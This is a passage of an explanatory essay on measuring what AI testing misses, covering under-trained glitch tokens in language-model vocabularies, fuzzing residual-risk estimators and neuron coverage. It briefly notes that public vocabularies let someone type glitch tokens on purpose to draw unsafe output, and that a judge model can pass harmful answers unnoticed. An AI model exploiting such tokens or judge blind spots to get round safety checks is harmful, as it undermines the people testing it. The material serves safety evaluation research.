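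GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were both trained on The Pile, a public collection of text, and only 10 vocabulary entries failed. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and 175 failed. The most famous glitch token, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is in GPT-2's vocabulary. It failed in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse that vocabulary, but not in GPT-2.

A few entries would go unseen even if both collections were identical, because byte-pair encoding keeps every intermediate step. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "TheNitrome" is a step toward "TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer uses the longer entry whenever the longer name occurs, so the shorter one hardly ever appears by itself.

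One document can also be enough to create an entry. The developers of StarCoder2, a code-writing model, published their tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace some odd entries to their sources. Several came from a single document that repeats filler text to illustrate the maximum length of Java variable names. Others, related to Swiss German, came from one file of solutions to a Wordle game. According to *From Where Words Come* (2026), 44% of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens are variable names or parts of them, and a tokenizer that fitted large code repositories less closely would have fewer.

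Tokenizer design also affects how many tokens are under-trained. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers that were built from the same text and share the first 90% of their entries. One filled the last 10% with more word fragments, and the other used multi-word phrases. The model whose tokenizer included the phrases had far fewer under-trained tokens.

### Finding them in the weights

A model stores two embeddings for each vocabulary entry. It looks up the input embedding whenever the entry occurs in the input, and it uses the output embedding to calculate how likely the entry is to come next. Both embeddings preserve traces of training.

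A token's input embedding changes when the token occurs in the training text. Otherwise, it changes only through weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. The embedding of a token that never occurs therefore shrinks toward zero, or keeps its small starting values if there is no weight decay. Either way, its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, is unusually low. Land and Bartolo use a low norm as their main sign of an under-trained token.

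This sign fails in models that use a single table for input and output embeddings. Every training step changes the output embeddings to make the wrong entries less likely. Entries that are never the right answer all move in roughly the same direction, so they end up close to one another. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of entries they know to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to get a reference. They then calculate every other entry's distance from the reference, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its output embedding and the reference. A small distance suggests that the entry went unused too. Developers who train their own model can make sure they have a reference by adding dummy entries that never occur in the training data, as the *MUTANT* experiment did.

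These measurements rank the entries by how likely they appear to be under-trained, but don't provide a cutoff. Land and Bartolo therefore test the top 2% on the model itself, leaving out entries that no text can produce and entries that contain only part of a character. For each remaining entry, they use three prompts that repeat it so that any competent model would continue with the same entry. If the model never gives the entry a probability of at least 1%, they count it as confirmed to be under-trained.

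This test is easy to pass because the model has just seen many copies of the entry and only needs to give it a small probability. An entry that fails is almost certainly one the model can barely use.

### Checking the method against real training data

Developers rarely publish how often each token occurs in their training data. The Allen Institute for AI provided these counts for OLMo v1.7, and Land and Bartolo compared them with the model's embeddings. All of their measurements correlated strongly with the counts, for common tokens as well as rare ones, across ten orders of magnitude.

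They also checked how many failures the 2% cutoff misses. Of the 993 most suspicious OLMo entries, 175 failed the repetition test. When they tested all 49,575 eligible entries, 191 failed, so the shortlist contained about 92% of the failures in a fiftieth of the entries. Only 16 of the other 48,582 entries failed, or about one in 3,000, compared with more than one in six on the shortlist.

In most of the models they studied, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary failed. The lowest figure was 6 of 65,536 entries, for Jamba. They tested only about 2% of each vocabulary, so they couldn't have found a higher failure rate than that. For Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of 2,966 candidates failed, which is 1.6% of the vocabulary. Since so many candidates failed, there were probably more failures just below the cutoff.

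The norms are only informative under suitable training settings. An earlier version of OLMo had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to rely on its output embeddings. For models whose weights are secret, they could only test behaviour, so they asked the models to reformat a list of strings without changing any of them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o garbled many of the strings that had failed in open models with a related vocabulary. Some other strings caused problems for Claude 2.1 but not for the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

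### Newer models and broader tests

OpenAI has used a larger vocabulary since GPT-4o, and in 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss, a model with that vocabulary. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports that the vocabulary of the larger version of gpt-oss has 201,088 entries. About 936 of them, or 0.5%, have very low norms. Nearly all of these are reserved placeholders or single bytes, so by this measure training missed almost no ordinary words.

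GPT-5 has the same vocabulary, and it still failed on some ordinary words in 2025. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word that means "people" in Malayalam. The similar meaning suggests that GPT-5 had learned something about the vocabulary entry, but not enough to copy it.

Other failures involved entries with unusually high norms, many of them Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. In a test of 49 such phrases, with four attempts at each, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly every time and never translated 19 correctly. The GPT models tended to be better at recognising phrases that appeared more often in a search of the code-sharing site GitHub, so exposure in training probably mattered. A low norm is therefore good evidence that training missed an entry, but a high norm does not show that the model learned it properly.

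Tests of behaviour alone give much larger figures. Li and colleagues asked models to repeat each vocabulary entry, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and count its characters. They classed an entry as a glitch token if a model failed any of these tasks. Of the 182,517 entries across three vocabularies, 7,895 (4.3%) were glitch tokens.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on every entry in their vocabularies, using the same kinds of question. On average, 14.9% of the entries failed. The rate was 17.17% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.86% for Qwen3.8 27B, the lowest of the ten. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 0.43% of entries as under-trained in Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with a vocabulary of the same size.

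| Test | Llama 8B entries that failed | Qwen3.8 27B entries that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo's repetition test | 556 (0.43%) | not tested |
| Tang and colleagues: repeating | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Repeating or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Repeating, spelling or counting | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

Spelling and counting account for 10,293 of the extra failures in Llama, a little under half. The rest come from a harder repetition test. Tang and colleagues ask the model to repeat the entry and require an exact copy. Land and Bartolo first show the model many copies, and an entry passes if the model gives it a probability of at least 1%. Tang and colleagues also include entries with incomplete characters, and they test the whole vocabulary instead of a shortlist.

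The choice of repetition test alone can change the count enormously. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) used one plain request to repeat each vocabulary entry and left out untestable entries, much as Land and Bartolo had done. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 4,743 of 31,771 entries (14.9%) failed, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in the base model.

Many entries that fail the broader tests certainly appeared in training. For example, Li and colleagues include "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled. They also count GPT-4's refusal to repeat an insult as a failure, although the refusal probably resulted from safety training.

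The model's general ability matters too. Llama 3.1 70B and 8B have the same vocabulary, but 15,878 entries failed in the 70B model and 22,026 failed in the 8B model. If Meta trained both on the same text, missing data can't explain the difference of 6,148.

Tang and colleagues reply to part of this objection by pointing out that at least 80% of every vocabulary passes the counting test, so the failures don't simply reflect a general inability to count. That is a fair point, but some strings are harder to count or spell than others, however often a model has seen them. I think the figures below 1% are the better guide to what training missed. The figures above 10% are useful for predicting how often a model will mishandle an exact string.

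### How often ordinary text contains them

These percentages are shares of the vocabulary, not probabilities. An entry that never appeared in the enormous sample of training text should be extremely rare in similar text.

Because the length of the list is known, it is possible to say how rare. Suppose tokens were independent draws. An entry with probability p adds p(1 − p)^n to the average missing mass after n training tokens. This contribution is largest when p is about 1/n, where it is roughly 1/(2.718n). With K entries in the vocabulary, the average missing mass is therefore at most about

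K/(2.718n).

For 200,000 entries and a trillion training tokens, the limit is about 7 in 100 million. The true figure could be higher, because real text doesn't consist of independent draws and users don't write exactly like the training data. But even a figure a thousand times higher would be less than one token in 10,000.

The entries that fail broader tests are much more common. Li and colleagues looked for their glitch tokens in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, totaling over 700 million tokens. On average, glitch tokens made up between 2.1% and 3.4% of each collection. That is at least 280,000 times the limit just calculated, so most of those occurrences must involve tokens that appeared many times in the models' training data.

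Tang and colleagues found at least one failing entry in 1.9% of the questions from four standard benchmarks. The share was 0.6% for school mathematics and 7.6% for programming problems. When they replaced failing entries with sequences of other tokens that spell the same text, only seven of 489 results changed, five from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. A model can evidently answer most questions without being able to spell every word in them.

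The failures matter more when a task depends on the exact string. Tang and colleagues gave five models three such tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying a text word for word, and completing an identifier in a program. For 70.7% of the failing entries they sampled, the model got at least one of the tasks wrong.

The rarity of under-trained tokens in ordinary use also offers no protection against someone who types one on purpose. Many vocabularies are public, and anyone can search them. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) links glitch tokens to unsafe output across many models, including commercial ones.

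### What the vocabulary can teach about safety training

Under-trained tokens are evidence of gaps in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They show that even an enormous amount of training can miss some inputs that the model will accept in use. They do not measure how much safety training misses. A word can be absent from every safety example and still be familiar from pretraining, so the model may well recognise a harmful request that contains it.

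Post-training may not fix flaws left by pretraining. Miyashita compared the output embeddings of Gemma 2 2B before and after post-training and found their main patterns almost unchanged. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, some patterns changed, but clusters of words that Miyashita considered unfit to print appeared both before and after. The comparison covers only the 30 strongest patterns in each model, so it is weak evidence about any single rare token.

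The method for finding these gaps doesn't carry over to requests either. It works because the vocabulary is a complete list of tokens and each token has its own embedding, which reflects some of its training history. A laboratory has no complete list of kinds of request, and the model has no separate set of weights for each kind. What it learned about handling requests for a home address, for example, is spread across weights that also affect its other responses.

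Requests missing from the safety data also differ from under-trained tokens in that they usually combine familiar tokens in unfamiliar ways, which models often handle well. For example, one failing entry in *GlitchPatch* is "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. The model took it for a fort-building game, but described the library correctly when it received the same letters as other tokens. Replacing tokens in this way fixed 85% of the failing entries across the ten models, without further training.

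Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested unfamiliar combinations more broadly. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, although its vocabulary allows many other ways. The word "cat" could also be split into "c" and "at", or into three letters. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and ordinary training uses only one. Zheng and colleagues randomly split the questions of 20 benchmarks into smaller pieces and compared the models' scores with their usual ones.

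| Model | Score kept with random cuts | Score kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

If each sequence of tokens counted as a separate kind of input, almost all of these inputs would be uncovered, yet the models kept most of their performance.

The models gained this ability during supervised fine-tuning, when they learn to answer instructions. Before that stage, they responded to oddly cut text with misspelled nonsense, even though they could recognize the words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat an oddly cut word 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the fine-tuned version. But neither version could reliably distinguish such a word from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues think the base model treats oddly cut text as badly spelled and continues in that style, while the fine-tuned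 model has learned to reply fluently whatever the question looks like.

An experiment supports this explanation. A small model fine-tuned without the template that separates a question from its answer didn't become robust, and the share of correctly spelled words in its replies fell from 79% to 7%.

This is encouraging for safety training, since fine-tuning on ordinary inputs changed how the models responded to inputs absent from the fine-tuning data. But replying fluently is a simpler behavior than refusing the right requests, and the benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, not refusals. The benefit also varied between models. With the same random cuts, OLMo lost 27% of its usual score and Qwen lost 7%, so coverage alone could not have predicted how much the unfamiliar inputs would lower each model's score.

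## How software testers estimate the risk that remains

Researchers can search a whole vocabulary for gaps, but not the whole set of possible requests. Software testers face a similar obstacle, because even a small program accepts more inputs than anyone could list. Unlike a laboratory with a usage log, however, they can easily run another hundred million tests, so they can estimate how much is left to discover and then check the estimate by testing further.

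### Fuzzing and code coverage

Fuzzing is automated testing in which one program, the fuzzer, runs another on many generated inputs. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, starts from a few valid files, called seeds, and changes them at random by flipping bits or inserting and deleting blocks of data. A second tool checks each run for errors. AddressSanitizer, for example, makes a program crash when it misuses memory, which exposes errors that would otherwise have no visible effect.

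Böhme (2018) reports in *STADS* that Google's fuzzing service was running about 10 trillion inputs a day on more than 50 open-source projects. About 25 years earlier, two researchers had predicted that it would probably never be possible to test a program on more than 100 million inputs without a failure.

Nearly all of these runs are uneventful, so testers also track code coverage, which is how much of the program their tests have exercised. They may count statements, basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch) or paths (the routes that runs take through the program). Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, because a line that divides by a number can pass every test and still fail when the number is zero.

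When testing has found no errors, it is hard to know when to stop. Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images. After 12 hours it had found 4,944 paths and no crashes, and the latest new path was 18 minutes old. After 24 hours it had found only about 150 more paths, but the latest was 31 seconds old. Judged by the time since the last discovery, the campaign was going better at 24 hours than at 12, although discoveries had slowed sharply.

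### Program behaviours as species

Böhme proposed treating each input as an animal and each program behaviour as a species. If the species are paths, a singleton is a path that exactly one input has taken. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the discovery probability, the probability that the next input triggers a behaviour that no earlier input triggered.

In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had 447 singletons after 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it had 95 singletons after 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. The expected wait for a new path had therefore risen from about 142,000 inputs to about 1.3 million.

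Böhme also used Chao's formula for the number of unseen species to estimate that AFL had found 78% of the reachable paths after 12 hours and 98% after 24. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, so the true share after 24 hours was at most about 95%. Testers rely on such estimates because they can't work out from a real program's code which parts are reachable, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out.

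All these figures apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If a tester limits file size, the estimate leaves out behaviour that only larger files trigger.

### From new behaviour to undiscovered errors

A tester mostly cares about errors, not paths. The link between them is a chain of two inequalities:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

- The residual risk is the probability that the next input triggers an error not yet found.
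- The discovery probability is the probability that the next input shows at least one new behaviour.
- The coverage rate is the average number of new behaviours that the next input shows.

If every undiscovered error counts as a new behaviour, the residual risk can't exceed the discovery probability, because any input that triggers such an error also shows a new behaviour. The discovery probability can't exceed the coverage rate, because an input that shows new behaviours counts once towards the probability but once per new behaviour towards the rate.

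Residual risk, discovery probability and coverage rate can differ widely. Suppose one input in a hundred enters an unexplored function and runs all 50 of its basic blocks, and one in a thousand of those inputs crashes the program. If no other code is unexplored and no other inputs cause crashes, the residual risk is 0.00001, the discovery probability is 0.01 and the coverage rate is 0.5 new blocks per input.

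The argument fails if an error can occur without any new behaviour. If species are paths alone, a crash on a familiar path is such an error. Böhme avoids this by defining a species as a path together with whether the program crashed on it, so the first crash on a familiar path counts as a new species. Until something crashes, this definition changes none of the counts, so the Good–Turing estimate is the same as with paths alone.

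That repairs the inequality, but the estimate is still insensitive to very rare crashes. If inputs had taken every known path at least twice, there would be no singletons and the estimate would be zero, even though a known path could still crash once in a billion inputs. The repair also depends on the error detector, because a run with an error that AddressSanitizer misses looks like an ordinary run.

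### Six programs and 8.2 months of fuzzing

To test the idea, Böhme added the estimators to AFL and ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six open-source programs, for a total of 6,000 hours. The programs ranged from 44,000 to 3.5 million lines of code. The table gives averages over the ten campaigns.

| Program | Paths found at 6 hours | Estimated share of all paths | Paths found at 100 hours | Estimated share of all paths |
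|---|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | 98.7% | 2,665 | 99.9% |
| wireshark | 427 | 98.0% | 456 | 99.3% |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 95.2% | 2,623 | 99.6% |
| openssl | 1,041 | 86.3% | 1,444 | 88.6% |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 71.8% | 2,568 | 99.6% |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 57.3% | 7,656 | 66.0% |

The early estimates could be too low or too high. After six hours, AFL had found 94% of the ffmpeg paths it would find in 100 hours, but the estimated share was 72%. For libjpeg-turbo, it had found 85%, but the estimate was 95%.

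Böhme reports that the average error in the estimated total number of paths fell to within 10% after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for openssl and libxml2. Nobody knows the true totals, so Böhme measured the error against each campaign's own estimate at 100 hours. This measures how soon the estimates settled, which is not quite the same as how accurate they were. The libxml2 campaigns were far from finished at 100 hours. When Böhme continued them to 800 hours, the average number of paths rose from 7,656 to 10,846.

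Böhme also forecast the number of paths up to four hours ahead, which was a fairer test because he could compare the forecasts with what AFL then found. From 18 hours onwards, the forecasts were within 2% for all six programs. But the counts were growing slowly by then. AFL found only 14 new ffmpeg paths between 48 and 100 hours, so a forecast of no change would also have been within 2%.

The evidence on the discovery probability itself was weaker. Böhme compared estimates from ten campaigns per program but had no independent measurement to check them against. The ten estimates for any one program were within the same order of magnitude, while estimates for different programs differed by up to four orders. The agreement between campaigns suggests that random error was small, but all ten could share the same bias.

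Good–Turing estimates are easy to check directly in a simulation with independent draws. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, simulates the three-letter keys of the German Naval Enigma. After 2,000 messages, the estimated chance that the next message would have a new key was 40.1%, and 41.2% of the next 1,000 messages had one. The gap is well within sampling error, but the simulation did not test a real fuzzer.

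### When one input shows many behaviours

An input takes one path but can run thousands of basic blocks. When blocks rather than paths are the species, the number of singletons divided by the number of runs estimates the coverage rate, which can exceed 1 and so is not a probability.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary program. Most runs pass through 20 to 30 blocks, but one rarely visited part has routes about 1,000 blocks long. The hundredth run is the first to enter that part.

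| Runs so far | Singleton blocks | Runs containing a singleton | Estimate from blocks | Estimate from runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| 99 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 3 | 10.21 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 3 | 8.07 | 0.02 |

A single run raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021 and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too high to be a probability. Any run that reaches the start of a long route will also reach most of the blocks that follow, so the new blocks aren't separate pieces of evidence.

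Lee and Böhme fix this by counting runs instead of blocks. After 100 runs, three contain at least one singleton, so the estimate is 0.03. Ma and Chao developed the method for Chinese poems, where rare characters tend to appear together in one line.

Leaving out one run at a time gives the same formula, because a removed run counts as new only if it reached a block that no other run reached.

Storing which blocks each run reached would take too much memory. For libpcap, a library that captures network traffic, a day of fuzzing produced about 468 million runs of a program with 14,355 blocks, so a table of every run and block would have over six trillion entries. Lee and Böhme instead store only the current singletons, grouped by the run that found them. When a later run reaches one of these blocks, they delete it from its group. They then need only count the groups that still contain a block.

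They also skip blocks that add no information. If only one run reaches a decision in the code, only that run can reach whichever branch follows, so they don't need to monitor the decision as well. This removed 43% of the blocks on average and made fuzzing 1.8 times as fast.

### How much the correction helps

Lee and Böhme tested both estimates on eight programs from FuzzBench, a standard collection for comparing fuzzers. They fuzzed each program 20 times, for 24 hours each time. To measure the discovery probability at a given moment, they ran as many further inputs as the fuzzer had already tried and counted how many showed something new.

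The run-based estimate's error was typically about 20% of Good–Turing's, but ranged from 2% for the database program SQLite to 95% for the image library libpng. In libpng, the runs are short and singletons seldom come in groups, so the two counts are nearly equal.

The difference would mainly affect when a tester decides to stop. The next table gives the average number of minutes before the discovery probability, or its estimate, fell to a chosen threshold.

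| Program and threshold | Measured | Singletons / runs | Runs with a singleton / runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 355.9 | 7.2 |
| SQLite, 1 in 10,000 | 328.5 | not within 24 hours | 348.2 |
| FreeType, 1 in 10,000 | 92.6 | 354.6 | 92.2 |
| libpng, 1 in 10 million | 291.7 | 565.1 | 539.3 |
| libpcap, 1 in 100 million | 1.6 | 780.7 | 567.2 |

With libpcap excluded, a tester who relied on Good–Turing would typically stop 127% later than necessary, compared with 17% for the run-based estimate.

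The libpcap comparison is a poor test of either method, although both estimates look very inaccurate there. After 1.6 minutes the fuzzer had tried only about half a million inputs, and another half million are far too few to measure a probability of one in 100 million.

To measure the residual risk directly, Lee and Böhme also used four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day. Good–Turing overestimated the risk by a factor of about 120 to 3,600, and the run-based estimate overestimated it by a factor of about 40 to 350. Most new behaviour is harmless, so even an accurate discovery probability is a very loose upper bound on the risk of an error.

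If the inputs are independent, a tester can get a tighter limit on the remaining risk by counting runs without an error. A program that fails with probability p on each input runs without an error on n inputs with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 124.8 million independent inputs without a crash, the tester could be 95% confident that the risk of a crash on each input was below 2.4 in 100 million. The discovery probability for libjpeg-turbo at that point was 76 in 100 million, about thirty times higher.

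Böhme argues that species counts give more accurate estimates of this risk than methods that ignore them. But the species-based figure is the weaker upper limit whenever more than three singletons remain. The discovery probability also indicates whether further testing would find anything new, requires no error detector, and is easier to correct when the inputs are not independent.

### When earlier results steer later inputs

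In the tests above, Lee and Böhme had switched off the feedback that makes modern fuzzers effective, so AFL ran as a blackbox fuzzer, which draws every input from the same distribution. When the feedback is on, AFL is a greybox fuzzer, which adds any input that reaches new code to its seeds, so later inputs are variations on earlier successes. This adaptive sampling causes an error in the estimates called adaptive bias.

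A common case involves "magic numbers", the fixed sequences of bytes that begin files in many formats. A program rejects any file without the right sequence, and random changes may take hours to produce it. Once they do, the fuzzer keeps the file and varies it. Many of the variations pass the check and run code that was practically unreachable before.

A sudden advance of this kind can make a forecast much too low. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had covered 70.5% of the statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

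Adaptive sampling tends to make the Good–Turing estimate too low for two reasons. The sample size includes many old inputs, generated when the fuzzer had little chance of reaching the code it can reach now. And when an input takes a new path, the fuzzer varies that input, so other inputs soon take the same path and the path is no longer a singleton.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. A tester who relies on them may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. Both these estimators and the direct limit of 3/n fail because the probability of hitting a given error rises during a greybox campaign, so the absence of errors among early inputs is weak evidence about later ones.

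An estimate for a single campaign can also be too high. Twelve hours into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the first two terms of the Good–Toulmin series would have predicted about 365 new paths in the next twelve hours, but AFL found about 150.

Böhme and colleagues proposed two types of correction:

- The reset estimator counts singletons only among recent inputs, starting again as the fuzzer adds seeds.
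- The mean local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed, estimates the chance that a variation of that seed shows something new, and averages these chances according to how often the fuzzer picks each seed.

Lee and Böhme later tested both estimators on the eight FuzzBench programs, and neither was accurate. The reset estimator was at least 100 times too low for every program and about 2,600 times too low on average. This may be partly because the formula, as Lee and Böhme give it, counts recent singletons but divides by the number of inputs in the whole campaign. The mean local estimator was about 70 times too high on average. Counting runs instead of blocks reduced the average error to about 33 times, and the error for SQLite to little more than twice. New seeds cause much of the remaining error, because each one has a high default estimate until the fuzzer has tried it.

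Böhme argued in 2018 that adaptive bias disappears in the long run, because a fuzzer that finds nothing new adds no seeds. That is true in the limit, but a tester can't easily tell whether a fuzzer has nothing left to find or is about to produce a magic number.

### Rules for stopping

Testers can stop when the estimated discovery probability falls below a threshold such as one in a million. They can also stop when the rate of discovery is low enough, for example when a campaign covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*).

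AFL has an optional rule that, after at least 100 passes through the seeds, stops the campaign at the end of any pass that finds no new path. In Böhme's experiment, this rule would have ended the openssl campaigns after six hours, when AFL had found 1,041 of the 1,444 paths it eventually found. It would have kept the ffmpeg campaigns going after 48 hours, when almost nothing remained to be found.

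The estimate fluctuates, so a tester who keeps checking it and stops the first time it falls below any threshold is likely to stop when it is too low. A 95% upper limit calculated for one fixed sample size doesn't account for this repeated checking. In their work on testing AI systems before release, Li and colleagues instead use an "anytime-valid" limit, which holds at every sample size at once with the stated confidence, so the tester can check as often as they like and stop at any time.

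### Applying this to conversations

A conversation is more like a run of a program than like a butterfly because it has many features at once, including a language, a tone, several topics and sometimes files or tools. These features depend on one another. One long conversation in a language that nobody else has used could add dozens of features to a log.

The run-based estimate handles this well. Suppose a laboratory labelled the features of the million requests in the invented log and found 30,000 features that each occur in only one request, all within the same 10,000 requests. The next request would bring 0.03 new features on average, but the probability that it had any would be only 1%. For whole conversations, the laboratory would count each conversation once, however many turns it had.

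Li and colleagues take the same approach to failures. They count a session as new if it contains a type of failure that no earlier session had. Their upper limit remained valid in an experiment where a session could contain several types of failure.

However, counting features misses new combinations of familiar ones. A request in Moroccan Arabic for someone's home address has no new feature if the log contains other requests in Moroccan Arabic and other requests for addresses, even if none combines the two. A laboratory can also count pairs of features as features, but each such addition makes more inputs count as new.

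The warning about adaptive sampling also applies to automated red-teaming tools that keep successful prompts and rewrite them. Such a tool works much like a greybox fuzzer, so the singletons in its record are a poor guide to what it will find next. A random sample of user requests doesn't have this particular problem.

Code coverage is of little use for a language model. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, but a model performs much the same calculations for every prompt, so a single conversation may run nearly all of its code. Researchers have therefore tried substitutes such as neuron coverage, which measures the share of the network's neurons that the tests activate.

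The first inequality in the chain also needs care, because the residual risk can be higher than the discovery probability when a model fails on an input that looks like those already tested. For example, o3 answered one of two requests for the same electrical details and refused the other. If a laboratory sorts inputs by topic, both requests are of one kind, so the second adds nothing to the discovery probability.

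A laboratory could follow Böhme and define a species as a kind of request together with a verdict on the response. The first failure on a familiar kind of request would then count as a new species. Böhme's framework requires that the same input always produce the same behaviour, but it allows for programs with random elements by treating the random choices as part of the input. For a language model, the same prompt with different random choices would count as a new input.

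The verdicts are harder to replace because AddressSanitizer checks for precisely defined errors, whereas a person or a judge model has to decide whether a response breaks the safety policy. If the judge passes a harmful answer on a familiar topic, the laboratory records the answer as a familiar kind with a safe verdict, so the failure changes neither the number of singletons nor the estimate.

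## Coverage measured inside the network

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which turns an input into a number. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring how many neurons a set of tests activates. In most of the networks it tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0. Neuron coverage is then

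(number of neurons that at least one test input activates) / (number of neurons).

Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage to look for errors. Their program altered test inputs to activate neurons that had stayed inactive and to make similar networks produce different outputs. In one case, a network for self-driving cars correctly steered left when given a photograph of a road, but steered right, into the guard rail, when the photograph was slightly darker.

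### Two variants and a small example

*DeepXplore* records only whether a neuron has been active. *DeepGauge* (2018) introduced several finer measures, including these two:

- **k-multisection coverage** takes the range between a neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data and divides it into k equal sections. The score is the share of all sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach.
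- **Neuron boundary coverage** looks outside those ranges. Every neuron has one region above its highest training output and one below its lowest, and the score is the share of these regions that the tests reach.

Suppose a network has one layer of four neurons, and each neuron's output ranges from 0 to 1 on the training data. Three test inputs produce these invented outputs.

| Test input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
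|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, inputs 1 and 2 activate neuron A and input 3 activates neuron B, so neuron coverage is 2/4, or 50%. With k = 4, each section is 0.25 wide. Neurons A, B and C reach two sections each and neuron D reaches one, so k-multisection coverage is 7/16, or 44%. Neuron B's output of 1.2 is above its training range, so the tests reach one of the eight outside regions, and boundary coverage is 12.5%.

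### Why the percentage is not a probability

Neuron coverage gives every neuron the same weight and ignores how often inputs occur, so these three figures would be the same whether half of all users or one in a million sent something like input 3. If nearly all requests resembled inputs 1 and 2, a test set with just those two would represent real use well, but its neuron coverage would be only 25%.

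A high score can be misleading too, because neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes faces from cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Ordinary faces and red cars would activate both neurons between them, but the tests could still miss that the network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. In a network of a hundred neurons, a single input that activated all of them would bring coverage to 100% while testing only one of the 2^100, or about 10^30, possible on-off combinations.

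Researchers working on image recognition were questioning the measure by 2019. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, cite several critical studies, including *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading*. One complaint was that coverage correlated poorly with the quality of the network. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) also mentions doubts about whether raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal when generating tests. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers and still listed the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

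### Harmful and harmless typos

Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria, including neuron coverage and the two variants above, on six language models. The models had between 12 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each text, they averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens.

Their main experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors or just to new text. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two sets of altered copies. One set had small changes that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How", and the other had small changes that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". They then measured how much each set added to the coverage of the original texts.

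The two sets of texts added almost the same amount of coverage. In decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and by 22.1 points with the changes that caused errors. Ren and colleagues report that the error-causing texts added only 0.32% more coverage on average, although their detailed results give 0.28%. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons they could test, so it is probably real, but it is far too small to show a tester whether a set of inputs contains failures.

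The criteria were better at measuring variety. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues compared a set of different texts with sets of slightly altered copies of a few texts. Coverage ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 configurations, each a combination of a criterion, a setting and a model. In another experiment, they compared texts from one category with texts from two, and coverage ranked them correctly in 30 of 33.

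Some of the mistakes occurred because coverage had reached its ceiling. At a threshold of 0.25, both the varied texts and the altered copies activated every neuron in BERT, an older Google model. Another criterion measures how the outputs within a layer vary together. Its score could fall when Ren and colleagues added tests, because similar texts reduce the variance. A corrected version gives different scores if the same tests are run in a different order.

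Coverage also helped somewhat to find errors. When Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts at random, the model answered 1,589 of them wrongly. When they kept the texts that raised any of three coverage scores and altered those further, the number rose to 2,045. That is 29% more errors, though they call it a slight improvement of 4.56 percentage points. Neuron coverage alone raised the number only to 1,604.

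### Looking only at directions related to harm

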